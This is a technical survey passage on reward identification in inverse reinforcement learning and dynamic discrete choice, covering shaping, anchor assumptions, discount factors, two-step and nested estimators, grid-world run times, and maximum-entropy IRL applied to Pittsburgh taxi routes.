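Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any function of the state can replace V here. For each function, there is one reward that produces the observed policy and has that function as its soft value function. The policy therefore gives no information about the values of states.

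If two rewards fit the same choices, subtracting their formulas removes the log π term. With h standing for the difference between their value functions, every reward that fits as well as r has the form

r(s,a) + β E[ h(s′) | s,a ] − h(s)

In the example, h is 18.32 for a new engine and 16.53 for a worn one. Adding these terms to the running-cost reward gives the penalty reward. For replacing a worn engine, the penalty reward is 0 + 0.9 × 18.32 − 16.53 = −0.04.

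Setting V to zero gives one reward in this set, r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s), which comes directly from the observed choice probabilities and fits them perfectly. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. Because every state then has the same value, the transition law does not affect choices, and this reward predicts that the manager will still replace 40% of worn engines when the workshop becomes unreliable. Other choices of h give predictions arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. Without further assumptions, the old records therefore do not narrow down how often the manager will replace worn engines under the new conditions.

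### Reward shaping

Machine-learning researchers found the same formula while studying how to guide a learning program with extra rewards. A robot that earns a reward only on reaching its destination may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so designers add small rewards for progress. Careless additions can backfire, for instance by rewarding the robot for going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer avoids this by choosing a "potential" h(s) for every state and adding βh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. They called this potential-based reward shaping.

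On each move, the change to the reward subtracts h for the state the robot leaves and adds βh for the state it enters. One period later it subtracts h for that second state, and after discounting this exactly cancels the βh added earlier. Over an infinite horizon only the initial −h(s₀) remains. The robot's actions can't affect this term, so it shifts the value of every policy equally and leaves the best policy unchanged.

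Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds for every transition law because their shaping term depends on the state that the robot actually reaches. An estimated reward r(s,a) instead contains the average of h(s′) under the old transition law, which is why the two rewards in the workshop example give different predictions when the law changes. The penalty reward's −0.04 for replacing a worn engine includes the full 18.32 for a new engine, as though replacement still always delivered one. Recomputing the average for the unreliable workshop changes this reward to −0.85 and the reward for replacing a new engine to −2.64. The predictions then match those of the running-cost reward. But the researcher would have to know h to make this correction, and the data do not determine h.

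### Anchors and restrictions on the reward

Economists usually solve this problem as both calculations above do, by picking an anchor action in each state and assuming that its reward is known. This assumption supplies the one number per state that the choices cannot determine.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Kang is right about fit, since any choice probabilities are compatible with any anchor. But the two anchors in the example lead to opposite predictions about the unreliable workshop, so when the model is used to make such predictions, the anchor is a claim about the manager that may be false. The anchor is most credible when there are independent reasons to believe it, for example when the action is to leave a service altogether, which plausibly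 yields no reward.

Rust's bus model contains a similar assumption. With 90 mileage bins and two actions, it has 180 unknown rewards but only 90 observed probabilities. Rust assumed that replacement costs the same amount in every bin, which removes 89 unknowns, and set the running cost of a new engine to zero, which removes one more. In the two-state example, these assumptions give a replacement cost of 3.44 and a running cost of 1.79 for a worn engine. The resulting reward is the running-cost reward with 3.44 subtracted from every entry, and subtracting a constant does not change behaviour in any environment. Rust's predictions for an unreliable workshop would therefore depend on Zurcher's replacement cost being the same at every mileage. That assumption is reasonable for parts and labour, but less so if worn engines have a lower resale value.

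Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, generalise the anchor. They prove that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough to identify the reward. An anchor action is the special case of a policy that always takes that action. One could instead assume that the average reward in each state is zero under a policy that picks every action equally often. In the example, this gives rewards of 1.32 for keeping a new engine and −1.32 for replacing it, and 0.42 and −0.42 for a worn one. These rewards also fit the observed choices perfectly, and they predict that 35% of worn engines will be replaced when the workshop becomes unreliable. There is no obvious reason to believe that a real manager's rewards for the two actions average zero. The general version is more useful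 when another data set records rewards under a known policy, because the researcher can then estimate the average instead of assuming it.

A parametric reward, such as a running cost that is linear in mileage, can also supply the missing numbers. If it has fewer coefficients than there are independent choice probabilities, it may fail to fit, so the data can test it. But having few coefficients is not enough to determine the reward, because the chosen form must also rule out the shaping terms. For example, a model with one constant reward for keeping and another for replacing has only two coefficients, yet adding the same amount to both changes nothing the researcher can observe.

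Engineers often assume that the reward depends only on the state, and methods that train a reward against a classifier rely on this assumption to separate the reward from the shaping term. The manager's behaviour is inconsistent with it. Keeping always leads to a worn engine and replacing always leads to a new one, so if the immediate reward depended only on the state, the manager would replace new and worn engines equally often.

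### Watching the expert somewhere else

A researcher can also observe more behaviour instead of assuming part of the reward. If the researcher records the same manager's choices after the workshop becomes unreliable, a replacement rate of 0.28 for worn engines would be evidence for the running-cost reward, while a rate of 0.44 would be evidence for the penalty reward.

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They consider two environments with the same states, actions and reward, but different transition laws or discount factors. A reward that fits both sets of choices must be a shaped version of the true reward in each environment, so the two shaping terms must be equal for every state and action. If they can be equal only when the potentials are constant, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

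The two workshops pass this test. Keeping the engine has the same consequences in both, so their potentials must be equal. Replacing it leads to a new engine in one workshop and to an even chance of a new or worn engine in the other, so the terms can match only if new and worn engines have the same potential. The observations also provide a check on the model, because the two workshops supply four choice probabilities and the reward has only three unknowns once the constant is set aside. If no reward fits all four probabilities, something in the model is wrong, perhaps the assumption that the manager optimises or that the reward stayed the same.

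The environments have to differ enough to be informative. Suppose replacement yields a new engine 99% of the time instead of half the time. The manager would then replace 39.8% of worn engines under the running-cost reward and 40.1% under the penalty reward. Distinguishing the two rewards by the replacement rate for worn engines would take around 100,000 decisions. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that when the equations linking the two environments are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

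Observing two managers with the same reward but different discount factors would also be enough to tell the rewards apart in this example. The more patient manager gives more weight to the future value of a new engine, so the difference between their choices helps separate that value from the immediate reward. But the researcher has to know both discount factors and believe that the managers share the same reward. Observing one manager in two environments avoids comparing people, though that manager's preferences may change with the environment.

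A deadline can play a similar role within a single environment. Suppose the manager's job ends on a known date and the manager does not care about the engine's state after that. In the last month, only immediate rewards matter, so the researcher can infer the difference between the immediate rewards of keeping and replacing from the choice frequencies. In the month before, choices depend on that same difference plus the discounted difference in value between having a new and a worn engine in the last month. The researcher can subtract the known immediate difference to find the discounted one, and so recover the reward up to a constant.

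In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) establish when this works for problems with a fixed horizon, no randomness in the transitions and a reward that does not change over time. They draw a graph with a point for each pair of state and action, and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. When every point can be reached from every other, a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. An arrow from one point to itself is enough to make the graph aperiodic. The engine example has such an arrow, because keeping a worn engine can follow keeping a worn engine. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should design the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is.

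The result can fail completely when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which the next state is equally likely to be any state, whatever the action. The reward in one state is 10 units higher than in the others, but no action makes that state more likely. The decision maker therefore chooses exactly as if all the rewards were equal, and longer records of its choices would not reveal the difference. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a deadline does determine the reward when transitions are random.

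### Restrictions that reveal the discount factor

All the calculations so far assumed that β was known. If the researcher sets β to 0 in the example and still uses replacement as the anchor, rewards of 2.20 for keeping a new engine and 0.41 for keeping a worn one also fit the choices perfectly. The same problem arose with the bus data.

To learn β, researchers look for two situations that offer the same immediate reward but lead to different futures. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) illustrates this with a study of American drug insurance by Finkelstein and colleagues. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their medicines while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient just below $2,510 faces the same price today as one well below it, but a higher price soon. Someone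 who ignores the future would behave the same way in both positions, so cutting back before the threshold is a sign that a patient is looking ahead.

In such a comparison, the difference in choices equals β times the difference in future value, and β is the only unknown. Abbring and Daljord show that this equation can have several solutions, because the future value itself depends on β. Researchers had often assumed that one such equation was enough to determine β. In a constructed example with three states, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices, because a person with the lower factor cares little about a large difference in the future, while a person with the higher factor cares a lot about a small one. Apart from values very close to 1, the equation can have only finitely many solutions.

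Magnac and Thesmar had used a different restriction, which is that the two-plan comparison described above has the same value in two different states. This makes the equation linear in β, so it has at most one solution when the future difference in the equation is not zero. In the same three-state example, the solution is β = 0.31. Abbring and Daljord object that the restriction is hard to check in practice because the comparison mixes immediate and future rewards. They also point out that some applied papers cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem as though it concerned only immediate rewards.

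The two approaches coincide in problems where one action resets the state, as replacing an engine does. Knowing that two immediate rewards are equal is then enough to determine β, provided the choices lead to different futures. For Zurcher, this would mean finding two mileages with equal running costs but different prospects. Modeling people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future takes two discount parameters, and for this case *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two such restrictions.

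Even when β is known, the researcher still needs an anchor. Abbring and Daljord set the reward of the reference action to zero in their main results and warn that this may affect predictions. The argument also relies on the assumed distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite Norets and Tang's finding that if the researcher allows any continuous distribution, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 is compatible with the choices.

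### Predictions that need no anchor

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. Suppose the government pays the manager 1 unit for each replacement, and the workshop is as reliable as before. With either the running-cost reward or the penalty reward, the predicted probability of replacement rises from 0.40 to 0.59 for a worn engine and from 0.10 to 0.19 for a new one. The payment adds the same known amount to both rewards, so the difference between them stays the same. That difference is still a shaping term because the transitions and the discount factor have not changed.

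The subsidy also makes a manager who starts with a worn engine 3.75 units better off under either reward, although one reward puts the value of the starting position at 21.64 and the other at 5.11. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the choices gives the same difference in value between any two policies. The researcher can even use the log of the choice probabilities as the reward when calculating these differences. The two rewards also give the same prediction when an option disappears. If a new rule forbids replacing new engines, both imply that the manager will replace 38% of worn ones.

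Economists had studied such predictions earlier. Aguirregabiria wrote in 2005 about identifying responses to hypothetical interventions without assuming a parametric form for the reward. *Another Look at the Identification of Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2010) returned to the subject with an application to retirement. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) examined which predictions depend on the identifying assumptions. Rawat and Rust quote the 2021 paper's conclusion as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

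The caution applies even to some changes that look like subsidies. Suppose the government offers to pay half the cost of replacement instead of a fixed amount. Under the running-cost reward as written in the table, replacement costs nothing, so the offer has no effect. Under the penalty reward, the offer raises the share of new engines the manager replaces from 10% to 24%. The researcher knows that the offer covers half the cost but doesn't know the amount, which depends on the anchor.

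A subsidy in dollars raises a related difficulty because the researcher has to convert it into units of the choice shocks. Rust's conversion relied on the estimated replacement cost, which depends on setting the running cost of a new engine to zero. The prediction also depends on β and on the shape of the shock distribution. With β at 0, the subsidy of 1 unit raises the replacement rate for worn engines to 0.64 instead of 0.59. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, point out that the researcher uses the assumed distribution twice, first to estimate the reward and again to solve the model under the new conditions.

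Even when a prediction depends on the reward, a weak assumption may be enough to determine the direction of the change. Suppose the researcher is unwilling to choose an anchor for the engine manager but is confident that the manager values a new engine at least as much as a worn one. This rules out the penalty reward. Under every remaining reward, the manager replaces at most 40% of worn engines once the workshop becomes unreliable. The researcher can then predict that the replacement rate will not rise, but not how far it will fall.

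## Grid-world tests of estimation from choice frequencies

Once one action's reward was fixed in the two-state example, the manager's choice frequencies were enough to calculate a reward by hand, without solving the manager's planning problem. Hotz and Miller built an estimator on this observation in 1993. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has to work out how a person with each trial reward would behave in future, whereas Hotz and Miller took the expert's behaviour from the observed choices. If the expert is optimising, the observed policy is the optimal one, and finding the value of a known policy takes only linear algebra.

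Machine-learning researchers later tested the method on grid worlds, which are simulated maps of square cells. They chose the reward and generated the expert's behaviour from it, so they could compare the estimated reward with the true one.

### The two steps

If the expert follows a known policy π, the value of each state satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) + β E( V(s′) | s,a ) ]

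The term −σ log π(a|s) is the average shock among those who choose a. The equation has no maximum or log-sum, so with n states it is a system of n linear equations. The Gumbel distribution simplifies the shock term but is not essential. Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate Hotz and Miller's more general result that choice probabilities determine the differences in value for any continuous shock distribution that allows every combination of shocks.

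The method is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, with the weights θ to be estimated. Rawat and Rust set out the steps:

1. Estimate the choice probabilities from the frequency of each action in each state, and the transition law from the recorded moves.
2. For each feature, solve a linear system for the discounted total that the expert will accumulate after taking action a in state s and then following the observed policy.
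3. Solve one more system for the discounted total of the average shocks from the next period onward.
4. Write Q(s,a) as the feature totals multiplied by their weights, plus the shock total, and fit the weights to the recorded choices with an ordinary logit.

The researcher solves K + 1 linear systems before the search for θ begins, and none during it. For Rust's bus model, this means three systems of 90 equations.

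In the two-state example, let θ be the extra monthly cost of running a worn engine and RC the cost of a replacement. A manager who replaces a worn engine now instead of keeping it avoids this month's θ and, in discounted terms, another 0.43 such months later. The manager pays RC now but makes 0.21 fewer replacements later. The manager also loses 0.25 in favourable shocks, because the average shock to the chosen action is larger in states where the choice is close. For a new engine the only difference is that there is no θ to avoid this month. The log-odds of replacement are therefore

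worn engine: 1.43 θ − 0.79 RC − 0.25

new engine: 0.43 θ − 0.79 RC − 0.25

The numbers in these formulas come from the observed policy and stay the same for every trial value of θ and RC. Setting the formulas equal to the observed log-odds, −0.41 and −2.20, gives θ = 1.79 and RC = 3.44, as before.

An action that resets the state makes the calculation shorter still. Replacement leads to the same future from either state, so the value identity gives V(new) − V(worn) = log 0.4 − log 0.1 = 1.39 without solving a linear system. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011) extended this idea to problems in which two actions can lead back to the same state within a few periods.

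### Noise from rarely visited states

The drawback of the shortcut is that it needs a choice probability for every state. The nested algorithm uses all the recorded choices to estimate a few weights, which determine the policy in every state, including those the expert rarely visited.

If the researcher sees the manager with a worn engine only once, the observed frequency of the manager's choice is 1, and the estimated average shock for that state is 0 instead of the true 0.67. With two observations, the estimate is still only 0.33 on average. This error also enters the estimated value of every state from which the manager might reach that one. Rawat and Rust say this noise makes the two-step estimator less precise than the nested algorithm.

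### Feeding the estimates back

In 2002 Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the two steps, a procedure called nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL). The researcher uses the estimated reward to compute new choice probabilities with the softmax rule, replaces the raw frequencies with them, and estimates the reward again. NPL reverses the order of Rust's algorithm by putting the search for θ inside the loop that updates the policy.

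If the procedure converges, a round returns the same choice probabilities it started with. The policy is then the softmax response to its own values, so it solves the soft Bellman equation for the estimated reward. The nested algorithm solves this equation for every trial reward, while NPL satisfies it only at convergence. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that the two algorithms then give the same estimate. However, convergence is not certain. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that the proof requires the initial frequencies to be close enough to the optimal policy.

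Suppose the researcher applies this correction to the engine example, starting from the implausible guess that the manager replaces half of all engines, new or worn. The first round gives the right θ but puts RC at 3.00. The fitted model still reproduces the observed replacement rates of 10% and 40%, so the second round starts from the right policy and gives the correct RC, 3.44. Models with fewer weights than observed probabilities usually need more rounds.

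Smaller errors in the first step affect the estimate of RC much less. If the initial estimate of the replacement rate for worn engines is 35% instead of 40%, and the logit still uses the full record of choices, RC changes by only 0.005. An initial estimate of 30% changes it by 0.019, about four times as much for twice the error. This is because the optimal policy maximises V, and V is almost flat near its maximum, so a slightly wrong policy has nearly the same value as the right one. This already holds in the first round, which is the two-step logit itself. Noise in the choice frequencies therefore has little effect when there is plenty of data, but in a state with one or two visits the error in the frequencies is not small.

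### Run times on simulated maps

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, applied Hotz and Miller's method to IRL. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL, which, like Rust's nested algorithm, solves the planning problem again at every step of the search. Sanghvi and colleagues later proved that the causal version of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to Rust's algorithm when the reward is linear in the features. The grid-world results therefore also test Hotz and Miller's shortcut against repeatedly solving the full planning problem.

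In Sharma and colleagues' simplest map, the expert travels around obstacles to a fixed target, and a random wind pushes it to a neighbouring cell 30% of the time. In a harder map called Objectworld, coloured objects are scattered over the grid. A cell's reward is positive if the cell is close to objects of two particular colours, negative if it is close only to the first colour, and zero otherwise. This reward is not linear in the distances to the objects, so the researchers represented it with a small neural network. Sanghvi and colleagues also used Objectworld, and added NPL and MountainCar, a standard control problem in which the state is a car's position and velocity.

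| Environment | Experiment | Maximum-entropy IRL (seconds) | NPL (seconds) | Two-step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, 32 × 32 | Sharma and colleagues | 584 | – | 271 |
| Fixed target, 128 × 128 | Sharma and colleagues | 15,062 | – | 3,119 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32, 2 colours | Sharma and colleagues | 9,116 | – | 1,580 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32, 2 colours | Sanghvi and colleagues | 639 | 31 | 14 |
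| Objectworld, 64 × 64, 4 colours | Sanghvi and colleagues | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |
| MountainCar, 100 × 100 | Sanghvi and colleagues | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |

The shortcut is 2 to 6 times faster in the 2017 experiments and 13 to 103 times faster in the 2021 ones. Part of the difference comes from how the two versions are programmed. Sharma and colleagues' version still traces the expert's expected path through the map at every step of the search. Sanghvi and colleagues compute the expected number of visits to each state once per round, and each step after that needs only matrix multiplication. In MountainCar, a step took 1.84 seconds with the shortcut and 114.86 seconds with maximum-entropy IRL.

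These ratios somewhat overstate the shortcut's advantage, because both teams solved the planning problem for maximum-entropy IRL by repeated substitution, the slow method that had also distorted Su and Judd's comparison. In MountainCar, it took 106 of the 115 seconds per step. Inverting a matrix of the same size took about 9 seconds, roughly the time a Newton step would take, so a few Newton steps would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Sharma and colleagues also found that the run time of maximum-entropy IRL rose almost exponentially with the discount factor, while that of the two-step method barely changed. Slow substitution explains much of this difference too.

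### When the shortcut loses

Both teams measured the error in the estimated reward mainly by computing the best policy for it and comparing that policy's value under the true reward with the value of the best policy for the true reward. By this measure, the two-step method matched maximum-entropy IRL on the fixed-target map with similar amounts of data.

The two-step method did worse on a map where the reward was harder to estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided a 16 × 16 grid into blocks of four cells and gave each block its own reward, which was zero in about nine blocks out of ten. With fewer than 20 recorded trajectories, both the two-step method and maximum-entropy IRL did badly. Maximum-entropy IRL approached the expert's performance with a moderate number of trajectories, while the two-step method needed more than 60 and gave more erratic results until then. In Objectworld, the two-step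 method needed about 40 trajectories and maximum-entropy IRL about 20.

Sanghvi and colleagues explain when to expect such a gap. With a linear reward, maximum-entropy IRL uses the data only to estimate how much of each feature the expert accumulates. In their Obstacleworld, every cell is either path, obstacle or goal, so a few trajectories are enough to show that the expert avoids obstacles, and the method can apply this to obstacles the expert never came near. The two-step method and NPL have to estimate the expert's choices cell by cell, and both did poorly until they had more data. In MountainCar, the researchers gave each of the 10,000 states its own feature, so maximum-entropy IRL could not generalise across states either, and all three methods needed about 400 trajectories.

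NPL can fail even with repeated rounds, depending on where data are missing. In another Obstacleworld test, Sanghvi and colleagues replaced the information about the expert's choices in part of the map with random choices. When this part was a diagonal corridor, NPL still recovered the reward as well as maximum-entropy IRL did, because the choices on either side of the corridor led towards the goal. When it was everything below the corridor, NPL failed to recover the reward at all, but maximum-entropy IRL still did well.

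The two teams' Objectworld results disagree. Sanghvi and colleagues found no difference between the methods with either little or much data, while Sharma and colleagues found that the shortcut needed twice as many trajectories. The size of the advantage evidently depends on details such as the expert's noise and the network, so the factor of two is not a reliable guide to other problems.

With enough data, all the methods performed about equally well, but this is only limited evidence that they recovered the true reward. A reward that differs from the true one only by a shaping term leads to an equally good policy on the map where the researcher estimated it. Sanghvi and colleagues therefore also used EPIC, a measure that compares two rewards directly and ignores shaping. In Objectworld, the two-step reward was much closer to the true one under EPIC than the other rewards were, although all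 of them led to similarly good policies. Sanghvi and colleagues regard this discrepancy as a limitation of EPIC, which is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the expert on the same map, but not if it is to predict behaviour on another one.

### Simulating the future

Solving linear systems also becomes impractical when there are many states. Hotz, Miller, Sanders and Smith (1994) used simulation instead. Starting from a state and an action, the researcher draws the next state from the estimated transition law and the next action from the observed choice frequencies, and continues for a fixed number of periods. The discounted sum of the rewards and average shocks along each path is one estimate of Q(s,a), and the researcher averages these estimates over many paths.

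The paths have to be long enough that rewards after they end would have little weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 periods ahead has a weight of only 0.5%. With a discount factor of 0.995, that weight is 78%, and a reward 500 periods ahead still has a weight of 8%.

Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, show that paths that are too short can give an estimate with the wrong sign. Their simulated consumers order recipes from a website and dislike ordering the same one repeatedly, with a weight of 0.1 on this dislike. In a model with 62,211 state-action pairs, paths of five periods gave an estimate of −0.045, which would mean that the consumers enjoy repetition. Paths of 50 periods gave the correct value.

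Their own method uses temporal-difference learning, which adds the current estimate of the next state's value after one step instead of following the path to its end. It also uses each path to update the value of nearly every state along it, whereas the 1994 method updates only the first. With five-period paths, the new method was about as accurate as the 1994 method with 50-period paths, and 6 to 14 times faster in the seven models where both finished. In the largest model, with 5.77 million combinations of state and action, the new method took under eight hours, while the 1994 method with long paths exceeded the computer's 24-hour limit.

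The advantage grew to about 70 times when Khwaja and Srivastava raised the discount factor to 0.995 in their smallest model. The new method used paths of 10 periods and the old one used paths of 500, and the new method had the smaller error for four of the five weights. But that model has only about 1,300 states, few enough to solve the linear systems exactly without simulation, so the larger models are a better guide to how useful the method is.

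### Rewards represented by neural networks

The two-step method is convenient mainly because the researcher can compute the total of each feature in advance. A neural-network reward has no fixed list of features, so Sanghvi and colleagues instead stored the expected discounted number of visits from every state and action to every state. For each action, that takes 100 million numbers with 10,000 states and a trillion with a million states.

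Oğuz and Bray found a way to store much less. The estimating equations depend on state values only through certain weighted sums. Each sum equals another weighted sum, of one-period rewards and average shocks, whose weights count discounted future visits. These new weights depend on the observed policy, the transition law and the discount factor, but not on the reward, so the researcher can compute them before training starts. To limit the number of weights, they combine the equations at random into a smaller set, with only slightly more equations than the network has parameters. They then look for the parameters that come closest to satisfying these equations.

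This cuts the time between training steps from hours to seconds. It also makes it easier to train a neural network from many starting points, the usual remedy for searches that stop at a local optimum. Because the slow part of the calculation does not depend on the starting point, using 1,000 of them took Oğuz and Bray only 7.7 times as long as using one. A network flexible enough to represent any reward still needs an anchor or a similar restriction, however fast it trains.

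### Experts who differ in unrecorded ways

All these estimators treat the choice frequencies in a state as one person's policy. If the record mixes experts with different rewards, the frequencies may not match any single expert's policy.

Suppose the engine records come from two kinds of manager. Both replace 10% of new engines, but one kind replaces 70% of worn engines and the other only 10%. If each kind contributes the same number of observations of worn engines, the pooled replacement rate for worn engines is 40%, and the two-step method again returns θ = 1.79 and RC = 3.44. The correct values are 3.04 and 3.95 for the first kind and 0 and 2.20 for the second, so the pooled estimate differs from both and from their average.

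The nested algorithm can average its likelihood over hidden types, but the two-step method needs separate choice frequencies for each type, and the researcher does not know who belongs to which. Arcidiacono and Miller addressed this in 2011 with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing each person's type and re-estimating the model:

1. Start with a guess at the share of each type, its choice probabilities and its reward.
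2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type, given that person's whole record.
3. Recount the choice frequencies for each type, weighting each person's choices by these probabilities.
4. Re-estimate the shares and the rewards with the same weights, and return to step 2 until the estimates settle.

Replacing a worn engine three times out of four is about 114 times as likely for a manager of the first type as for one of the second. If the two types are equally common, the method therefore gives the choices of a manager with this record a weight of 99% in estimating the first type. The method works because each person's type is fixed, so a long record reveals it. With only one or two choices per person, the data could hardly distinguish two types from a single type with larger shocks.

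Hidden types make estimation slow again, partly because the researcher usually has to start the search from many points. *Faster estimation of dynamic discrete choice models using index invertibility* (2023) presents a method that needs fewer starting points and less computation at each one. In simulations with a sample size of 500, the method cut the time for Arcidiacono and Miller's estimator from over 12 hours to less than one hour.

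## Route choice by taxi drivers and Google Maps users

Maximum-entropy IRL began as a way to predict taxi drivers' routes across Pittsburgh. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They wanted to infer a reward that described what the drivers collectively cared about in a route, and to use it to predict and recommend routes.

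### Predicting a taxi's route

A state in their model is one of more than 300,000 road segments, and an action is a move onto a connecting segment. Transitions are deterministic, since a driver who turns left always ends up in the street on the left. Each trip has its own destination, where the costs stop, but all trips share the same reward weights. The reward is a cost linear in 22 features of the route: the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. The researchers converted the costs to seconds by assuming that drivers travel at 65 miles per hour on interstates. On this scale each road segment adds 1.4 seconds, which slightly penalises routes with many short streets.

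They discarded about 30% of the roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest and tested them on the remaining 7,403 trips, predicting each route from its start and destination.

Three other models made predictions for the same trips. The simplest predicts the fastest route at typical road speeds. Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, chooses weights to make the driver's route better than every alternative by a clear margin. The action-based model treats each turn as a separate choice and gives a turn a higher probability when the best remaining route after it is better.

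| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The advantage of maximum entropy is statistically significant, but its predicted routes share only six percentage points more of the distance with the drivers' actual routes than the fastest routes do. The model's features left out the time of day and the weather, which the drivers knew and could respond to.

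Because the model gives every route a probability, we can also use it to infer where a driver is going. Suppose a taxi is equally likely to be heading for a western or an eastern destination. Its first few turns take it 2 units of cost closer to the western one and 2 units further from the eastern one. By Bayes' rule, the western destination is now e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the eastern one. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper, uses the taxi records to predict the next turn, the whole route and the destination.

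### Matching the expert's features

The method builds on an idea that Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected reward is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A learner can therefore match the expert's expected reward without knowing the weights, by finding a policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert's.

The difficulty is that many policies have the same totals. Suppose three routes to the airport differ only in having zero, one and two left turns, and drivers average 0.5 left turns per trip. Half the drivers could be taking the first route and half the second, or three quarters could be taking the first and a quarter the third.

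Ziebart and colleagues chose between such possibilities using the principle of maximum entropy, from a 1957 paper by Jaynes. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log p over its outcomes, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the data, so the model favours no route more than the feature totals require.

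In the airport example, this distribution gives the three routes probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. Its entropy is 0.90, compared with 0.69 and 0.56 for the other two distributions. Each additional left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.434, which is e to the power −0.83, so the drivers behave as if each left turn lowered a route's reward by 0.83 units. In general, a route's probability is proportional to e raised to its total reward, and the reward weights are the values that make the expected features match the observed ones.

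### From matched features to the softmax rule

When transitions are random, a driver chooses actions but cannot choose how the trip turns out. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore maximised the entropy of the actions alone, each conditional on what the decision maker knows at the time. With discounting, this causal entropy is

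H(π) = E[ Σₜ βᵗ ( −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

Let F(π) stand for the policy's expected discounted feature totals and F_E for the expert's. The problem is to maximise H(π) subject to F(π) = F_E. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve it with Lagrange multipliers, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Give each feature a multiplier θ and form H(π) + θ·( F(π) − F_E ).
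2. Hold θ fixed. F_E is then a constant, and the rest is the expected discounted sum of θ·f(s,a) − log π(a|s). This is a Markov decision process with reward θ·f(s,a) and a bonus for acting unpredictably.
3. Write Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + β E( V(s′) | s,a ). In each state, the best policy maximises Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) ], with probabilities that sum to 1. At the maximum, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same for every action, so π(a|s) is proportional to exp( Q(s,a) ).
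4. That common amount is the value of the state. Because the probabilities sum to 1, V(s) = log Σₐ exp( Q(s,a) ).
5. Adjust θ until the policy's feature totals equal the expert's.

Steps 3 and 4 give the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation, which economists derive from Gumbel shocks with σ = 1. The multipliers θ, introduced to penalize mismatched features, are now the weights of a reward.

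The 2010 paper also gives a reason for the principle that does not depend on how people make decisions. Suppose the researcher's score is the average log probability that their predicted policy gives to the observed actions, and an opponent chooses the expert's true policy from all those that match the features. The maximum causal entropy policy has the best worst-case score.

### The same estimator as the economists' logit

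To see how to adjust θ in step 5, start from the softmax rule, which says that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). A taxi trip has no discounting and no chance, so adding this up over the trip cancels every V except the first:

log P(route) = θ·f(route) − V(start)

If one weight rises slightly, the first term changes in proportion to that feature's total on the observed route. V(start) changes in proportion to the total that the model expects. Averaged over trips, the slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is therefore

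expert's feature total − model's feature total

The slope of the log-likelihood is zero when the model's average features match the drivers', so the weights from feature matching are the maximum likelihood estimates. In the airport example, a model that gives left turns a weight of zero predicts one per trip, but the drivers average 0.5. The slope is therefore −0.5, and the search lowers the weight until it reaches −0.83.

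This is also the slope of the likelihood in Rust's nested algorithm when the reward is linear. With random transitions, the V terms cancel on average instead of exactly. With a discount factor below 1, they cancel only if the choice in period t has weight βᵗ in the likelihood. Rust weighted every month equally, so the two methods could produce slightly different estimates from the same bus records. Both would still approach the true reward weights if the model were correct.

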